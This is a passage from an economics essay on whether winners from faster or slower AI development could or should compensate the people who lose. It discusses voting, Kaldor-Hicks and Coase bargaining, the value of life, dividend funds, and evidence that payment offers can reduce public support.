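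She doesn't need all four of them to win a vote, though. She, the person at 3 and one of the two people at 2 make a majority, which she can secure for a little more than $4. The person at 1 and the other person at 2 then lose $12 between them and are paid nothing.

If she can choose the pace as well as the payments, she gains even more by exceeding the efficient pace. Her best offer to those two allies is a pace of about 5.7, the mean of the three ideals in her coalition, with payments of about $20. The two people she leaves out lose $34. If she needed everyone's consent, she would have to pay for all the losses, and her best offer would be a pace of 4. A majority vote on pace and payments together can therefore produce a worse outcome than a unanimous agreement, although a majority is much easier to get.

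The coalition would also be fragile. The two people left out could offer her ally at 2 a few dollars to return to the old pace, and she could then outbid them. Once people vote on how to divide money as well as on the pace, the median voter theorem no longer guarantees a stable winner.

Paying individuals for their votes is a crime in most democracies, but a legislature can allow faster AI development and pay the majority in the same bill. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed something similar in 1896. According to Bergstrom, Wicksell wanted every vote on public spending to also decide who would pay for it.

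Raising the money through taxes adds a cost, because taxes can discourage work. If a 1% rise in the tax rate reduces total work by 0.2%, Bergstrom's formula implies that everyone can gain from an extra dollar of public spending only if it brings at least $1.25 of benefits. If compensation had the same extra cost, a payment of $16 would cost taxpayers $20, which is still less than the $36 the bargain is worth. The bargain would fail if each dollar of compensation cost taxpayers more than $2.25.

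### Paying for delay

The same bargain also works when the outlier wants slower development. If five people's ideal paces are 12, 11, 11, 10 and 1, a majority chooses 11. Slowing down to 9 is worth $36 to the person whose ideal is 1 and costs the others $16 in total, so she could pay them to accept the slower pace.

Someone who wants slower AI development has a harder time funding compensation than a shareholder who wants it faster. The shareholder can pass on revenue from faster development, but a lower risk of catastrophe doesn't give the cautious person any money, so she has to pay out of what she already owns. If she has only $10, her willingness to pay is also $10, and the slower pace fails the willingness-to-pay test however much it matters to her. So even when both sides have equally strong preferences, the side that wants speed will often find it easier to compensate the other.

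### Compensation that could be paid and compensation that is

Economists usually ask only whether the winners could pay the losers. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, explains that Kaldor had in mind the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. Kaldor thought it was enough to show that consumers could have compensated the landowners and still gained. Whether the landowners should actually be paid was, in his view, a political question on which economists had no special authority.

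In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) also denied that compensation should always be paid, but he worried more about leaving it out. He wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" because reformers had seldom compensated the people they hurt. He advised economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensation, and to count any loss of production the plan would cause. Some reforms with small gains would then not be worthwhile.

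According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had already taken a stricter view in 1894, arguing that compensation should count only if it is actually paid.

Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, gives an example that supports the Pareto criterion. Dives lives in a castle, and the hovel of a poor man, Lazarus, slightly spoils his view. Dives would pay more to have the hovel moved to a worse neighbourhood than Lazarus would need to accept the move. If Dives pays him, both men gain. If Dives has him moved without paying, the change still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, but Lazarus has lost a decent place to live so that Dives can have a slightly better view. Faster AI development that enriched shareholders and put translators out of work could also pass the test, even if nobody compensated the translators.

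The test can also give contradictory results, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. In his example, a change leaves two people with more of one good in total and less of another. Suppose faster AI development replaces some human care with help from AI, and Ann and Ben receive the following each week.

| | Slower pace | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 sessions of human care | 1 session of human care |
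| Ben | 1 session of AI help | 2 sessions of AI help |

Ann and Ben would each rather have one session of each kind than two of the same kind. If the pace rises, Ben can give Ann one of his AI sessions. This leaves him no worse off than before and makes her better off, so the faster pace passes the test. But if the pace falls again, Ann can give Ben one of her care sessions. This leaves her no worse off than under the faster pace and makes him better off, so the slower pace also passes.

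The contradiction arises because neither of them actually has to give the other anything. If the pace rises and Ben actually gives Ann a session, both are at least as well off as before. As long as Ben prefers AI help to human care when he can have only one session, no return to the slower pace could then leave them both at least as well off as they are after that transfer.

Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. Broome notes that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that the double test can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

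Total willingness to pay can differ from the result of the Kaldor–Hicks test. People state what they would pay at today's prices, but large payments from winners to losers would change what people buy and therefore prices. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the winners may then be unable to compensate the losers even when the total is positive. Feldman points out that this problem disappears if relative prices stay the same, so the total is reasonably reliable for judging a short delay or a slight acceleration. It is much less reliable for judging a pace that would make most office work far cheaper relative to food, land and human care.

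### The starting right and the cost of bargaining

Whether the majority should receive money or pay it depends on who has the right to set the pace. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argues that harm is always reciprocal. A rancher's cattle harm a farmer by trampling crops, but stopping the rancher from keeping cattle harms the rancher, so someone has to decide which of them may harm the other.

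In Coase's example, a rancher's third steer destroys $3 of a farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give up the steer, so keeping it still means forgoing $3. He keeps the same number of cattle either way, as long as bargaining costs nothing.

The five people would likewise settle on a pace of 4 from either starting point, but the starting point determines who pays. If the majority has the right to a pace of 2, the person at 12 must pay the other four at least $16 in total to accept a pace of 4. If she has the right to a pace of 12, slowing to 4 costs her $64 and is worth $384 to the other four, so they would pay her at least $64 to accept it.

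When the risk of death is large, people would need far more money to accept faster development than they could pay to prevent it. Whether the majority starts with the right to block faster development would therefore determine the pace as well as who gets paid.

Coase thought that bargaining was costly in practice. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If these costs are too high, no one makes the bargain, and whoever had the right at the start keeps it. If going one step faster would earn five AI companies a combined $150 million and cost a million other people $100 each, the companies could pay $100 million in compensation and keep $50 million. But the bargain wouldn't be worth making if reaching an agreement cost more than $50 per person compensated.

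Large groups have another problem, which easy communication wouldn't solve. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a change that everyone must agree to, where each person knows only what it is worth to themselves. If those values are independent, the chance that the group agrees to an efficient change falls toward zero as the group grows.

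People have a reason to overstate how much compensation they need. Suppose 60% of people would accept a faster pace for $50 and 40% would need $150, for an average of $90. The companies would gain $120 per person, which is enough to compensate everyone, but nobody can tell the two groups apart. If the companies offer $150 to people who say they need it, everyone will say so, and the companies will pay out more than the $120 per person they gain.

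Requiring unanimity blocks good bargains in a large country. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it can also approve bad bargains. An offer of $60 per person would win by 60% to 40% and raise total value by $30 per person, but the 40% would each be $90 worse off even after the payment. The same offer would also win if the companies gained only $70 per person, although people's losses from the faster pace would then exceed the companies' gains.

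### Paying for a risk of death

Courts usually make companies pay for harm after it happens. That can't work for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue or collect the money. People would have to receive any compensation for that risk before the company took it.

The price would also rise faster than the risk. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person’s life*, explains that people who are more likely to die are less likely to be able to spend the money, so each dollar is worth less to them. Let d be a person's risk of death and L the loss from death in dollars. If they can enjoy the payment only if they survive, the least they would accept is

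L × d/(1 − d).

With an L of $10 million, the company would have to pay about $101,000 for a 1% risk, $10 million for a 50% risk and $990 million for a 99% risk. The price rises without limit as the risk approaches certainty. The formula understates the price because it treats the millionth dollar as worth as much as the first. Under Jones's wellbeing function, no payment is enough for a risk above one in seven.

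Compensating a whole country for even a small risk that a company imposes on it is expensive. At $10 million per life, a $2 trillion company that gave away everything it owned could compensate 340 million Americans for a risk of death of only about 1 in 1,700. That is less than a hundredth of the 10% risk that some experts expect from AI as a whole. If the company had to pay in advance, few investors would support a pace they thought was even slightly dangerous.

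*Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) takes the objection further. No finite sum could compensate someone for being killed immediately if they couldn't leave the money to anyone, because money is no use to the dead. Economists avoid an infinite cost by asking what many people would each accept in return for a small risk of death. Broome thinks this takes advantage of people's ignorance of who will die.

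Suppose a government lets AI run an ambulance service early, and expects errors to kill 100 people in a population of 50 million. Each person faces a risk of 1 in 500,000, for which they might accept $20, so compensating everyone would cost $1 billion. But if the government opened a sealed envelope naming the 100 people, no amount of money would get their consent. Broome argues that leaving the envelope sealed doesn't make their deaths less bad. He adds that, under the usual method, a project that kills a thousand unknown people can look better than one that kills a single known person.

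His argument is strongest when someone is almost certain to die. But if the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, because the envelope would contain either everyone's name or no names. So a government couldn't know in advance, as it could with the ambulances, that some people would refuse every offer if they knew the facts.

Several economists replied to Broome in 1979. James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued that the only test of whether one project is better for everyone than another is whether everyone affected agrees to it. Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes their reply and sides with them. On this view, if 50 million people know the risk and freely accept $20 for it, their agreement is what counts, even though some of them will die. The reply helps supporters of faster AI less than it first seems,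 because one person who refuses every offer would prevent unanimous agreement.

Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, points out that people who care about their heirs might accept a finite sum for certain death. In his example, a person consumes $25,000 a year and values small risks of death at a rate of $5 million per life. That person would be indifferent between living and dying if their heirs received an extra $67.5 million. A payment to heirs can't compensate for extinction, because the heirs would die too.

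Broome doesn't conclude that governments must reject every project that kills someone. No number of roses could compensate a person for a serious loss, but that would show only that roses are a poor measure of the loss, not that it is infinitely bad. Money is similarly inadequate for measuring death. On his view, a project that passes the compensation test can be justified if the winners actually pay, but failing the test can't show that a project is wrong.

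This matters for the pace of AI because people may die whether development speeds up or slows down. Money couldn't compensate them, so neither change would pass the test. A government would have to compare the deaths and other effects directly, as a utilitarian would.

### Dividends, funds and payments to host towns

Compensation is more practical for lost wages and higher bills, and companies and researchers have suggested several ways to pay it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI company that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. That would be over $1 trillion a year, far more profit than any company has ever made.

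In 2021, Sam Altman proposed a fund that would collect shares worth 2.5% of large companies' market value each year, plus a land tax, and distribute the proceeds to adult citizens. In 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Alaska already has a similar fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a dividend since 1982.

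Other payments go to people who live near AI projects. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity that its data centres wouldn't raise residents' bills, and to stop asking towns for property tax reductions.

| Payment | Who pays | How much | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | A share of profits above a very high threshold | After AI has become hugely profitable |
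| Altman's fund | Large companies and landowners | 2.5% of market or land value a year | Every year, even before profits arrive |
| Alaska's dividend | A state fund built on oil revenue | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 per resident | Every year |
| Microsoft's promise | Microsoft | The extra cost of supplying its data centres | While it uses the electricity |

The Windfall Clause would do little for a translator who loses her job next year, because the money might arrive decades later or not at all. Altman's fund would pay sooner, since a company's market value already includes the profits investors expect. A company worth $2 trillion would contribute $50 billion in shares a year, or roughly $200 per American adult. That might be enough for someone who would accept faster development for $100 a year, but not for someone who loses a $50,000 salary.

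Equal dividends are simple to pay but poorly targeted. If each of the 64% of adults who call AI's pace too fast needed $100 a year to accept it, paying every adult $100 would cost about 56% more than paying only those people. A government couldn't limit the payment to people who say they dislike the pace, since others would say so too. It could pay people in occupations that AI had visibly harmed, but that would leave out people who mainly fear a catastrophe.

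Dividends also raise Coase's question of who owns what at the start. Alaska could share its oil money because the state had a legal claim to the oil, but the public has no such claim to AI companies' profits. If a legislature created one, for example by requiring companies to hand over shares in return for permission to build more powerful systems, the companies would be buying a right from the public. Without such a claim, a dividend depends on a tax that companies can fight or a promise they can refuse to make.

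A town is in a better position to bargain than a country, because the company needs the town's permission and one agreement can cover every resident. If a data centre would cost each of 1,500 households $400 a year, full compensation would come to $600,000 a year, which a company spending billions of dollars on the building could easily afford. But the town can sell only what belongs to it, such as its quiet and water. Its residents may accept a payment and let the company build a more dangerous AI system, while people elsewhere share the risk and receive no compensation.

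### When an offer of money reduces support

Offering compensation can also reduce acceptance. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee describe a survey of 305 residents about a possible nuclear waste site. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% were willing to accept the site when the question didn't mention money, but this fell to 24.6% when the researchers added an offer of compensation. In a second survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

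In a vote, the offer would have turned the first survey's narrow win into a heavy defeat. The amount, which went up to $8,700 per person, made no difference. If people had rejected the first offer only because it was too low, a higher one should have won some of them back. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that money crowds out civic duty. In their view, residents who had been willing to accept the site because the country needed one rejected it once they saw it as a business deal.

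An offer might also make people suspect that a site is dangerous. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) discuss this kind of explanation and cite a survey by Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes, which found that it fitted only about a third of the experiments surveyed. Many of those experiments involved simple tasks, such as picking up objects, so a payment could hardly reveal a hidden danger. AI is different because most people know little about the risk and may reasonably wonder why a company is offering them money.

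Payments may fail to increase support even when they don't reduce it. For *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990), Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. An offer of yearly payments didn't significantly reduce opposition. Residents' views depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was, and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest strict federal standards and local control over the site.

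In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning a local data centre fell when the alternative came with safeguards, which is weak evidence of the same pattern. The poll included no offer of money, so it doesn't show that safeguards work better than payments.

The Swiss result probably doesn't carry over fully to the pace of AI. The payment made the site lose support among people who had been willing to accept it, many of whom seem to have considered accepting it a duty. Most Americans already oppose the current pace of AI, and few of those who support it are likely to see faster AI as a personal sacrifice for their country, so fewer supporters have a sense of duty that payment could weaken. The exceptions might be people who support speed because they want to help patients or keep ahead of China.

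How companies describe the payment could also matter. A dividend from a fund that citizens own may feel like a fair share of the profits, while the same amount offered in return for accepting a risk may feel like a bribe. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to three groups and asking whether they support the same faster pace, offering one group no payment, another a $500 dividend and the third $500 in compensation for the risk. If the dividend raised support and the compensation lowered it, people would be reacting to how the payment was described and not to the amount. No one seems to have published such a test for AI.

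### Keeping the promise

Voters who accept faster development in return for payments take the risk before they get the money. Once a company has built and released a more capable system, voters can't easily take back their consent. By then, the company may also have enough political power to stop the payments. Voters who expect this should demand more money or refuse the deal.

Governments can break promises too. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, although the payment had been popular for decades. A fund for AI could face similar pressure in a recession.

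Companies could make their promise more credible by paying before they speed up. They could transfer shares to an independent trust, which would benefit the public even if later managers regretted the agreement. A government could also allow the pace to rise in steps, permitting a company to take each step only after it had made the required payment. This would limit what people lost if a company broke its promise, though it would not help if the first step caused a catastrophe.

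Agreements to pay for delay have their own problems. A company could take the money and continue the work in secret, so someone would have to inspect its computing power. It could also threaten to go faster than it wanted to, to get a larger payment. Coase noticed that the rancher in his example might enlarge his herd for the same reason, but he thought this would affect only the bargaining, not the eventual number of cattle. With AI, the threat itself could be dangerous if a company had to start building a more powerful system to make it believable. Payments could also attract new companies that wanted to be paid to stop, and a rival that had not signed could carry on.

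### People abroad and people not yet born

Most of these schemes would pay citizens of the country where AI companies are based, though the Windfall Clause is meant to benefit humanity more widely. Compensating people elsewhere too would leave much less money for each person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the company worth $2 trillion could compensate the world's 8.2 billion people for a risk of death of only about 1 in 41,000.

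An economist could make the bill much smaller by using what people in each country would pay for safety. Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for doing this in its estimates of the damage from climate change, which count one Swiss life about the same as 20 Bangladeshi lives. Governments of poor countries objected strongly to similar figures prepared for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and published in 1995. Broome would instead treat a year of healthy life as roughly equally valuable to everyone, and use that value to work out how much a dollar is worth to each person.

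Failing to compensate people in poor countries is especially hard to defend because compensating them would take less money. If a Bangladeshi worker would accept $500 for a loss for which an American would want $10,000, an analyst who adds up dollars will count her loss as small. But a company that gains from the faster pace could also afford to pay her. If it doesn't, she is in the same position as Lazarus, and is easier to ignore because she would have accepted so little.

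People who are not yet born can't agree to a bargain or collect a payment today. A permanent fund that spends only its investment returns could pay them later, as Alaska's fund is meant to do for future residents. That might compensate them for inheriting a worse job market or higher energy costs, but it could not compensate anyone for extinction. Paying people alive now doesn't compensate their descendants for any harm. This may be one reason an offer of money for themselves did not persuade Nevadans who worried about future generations.
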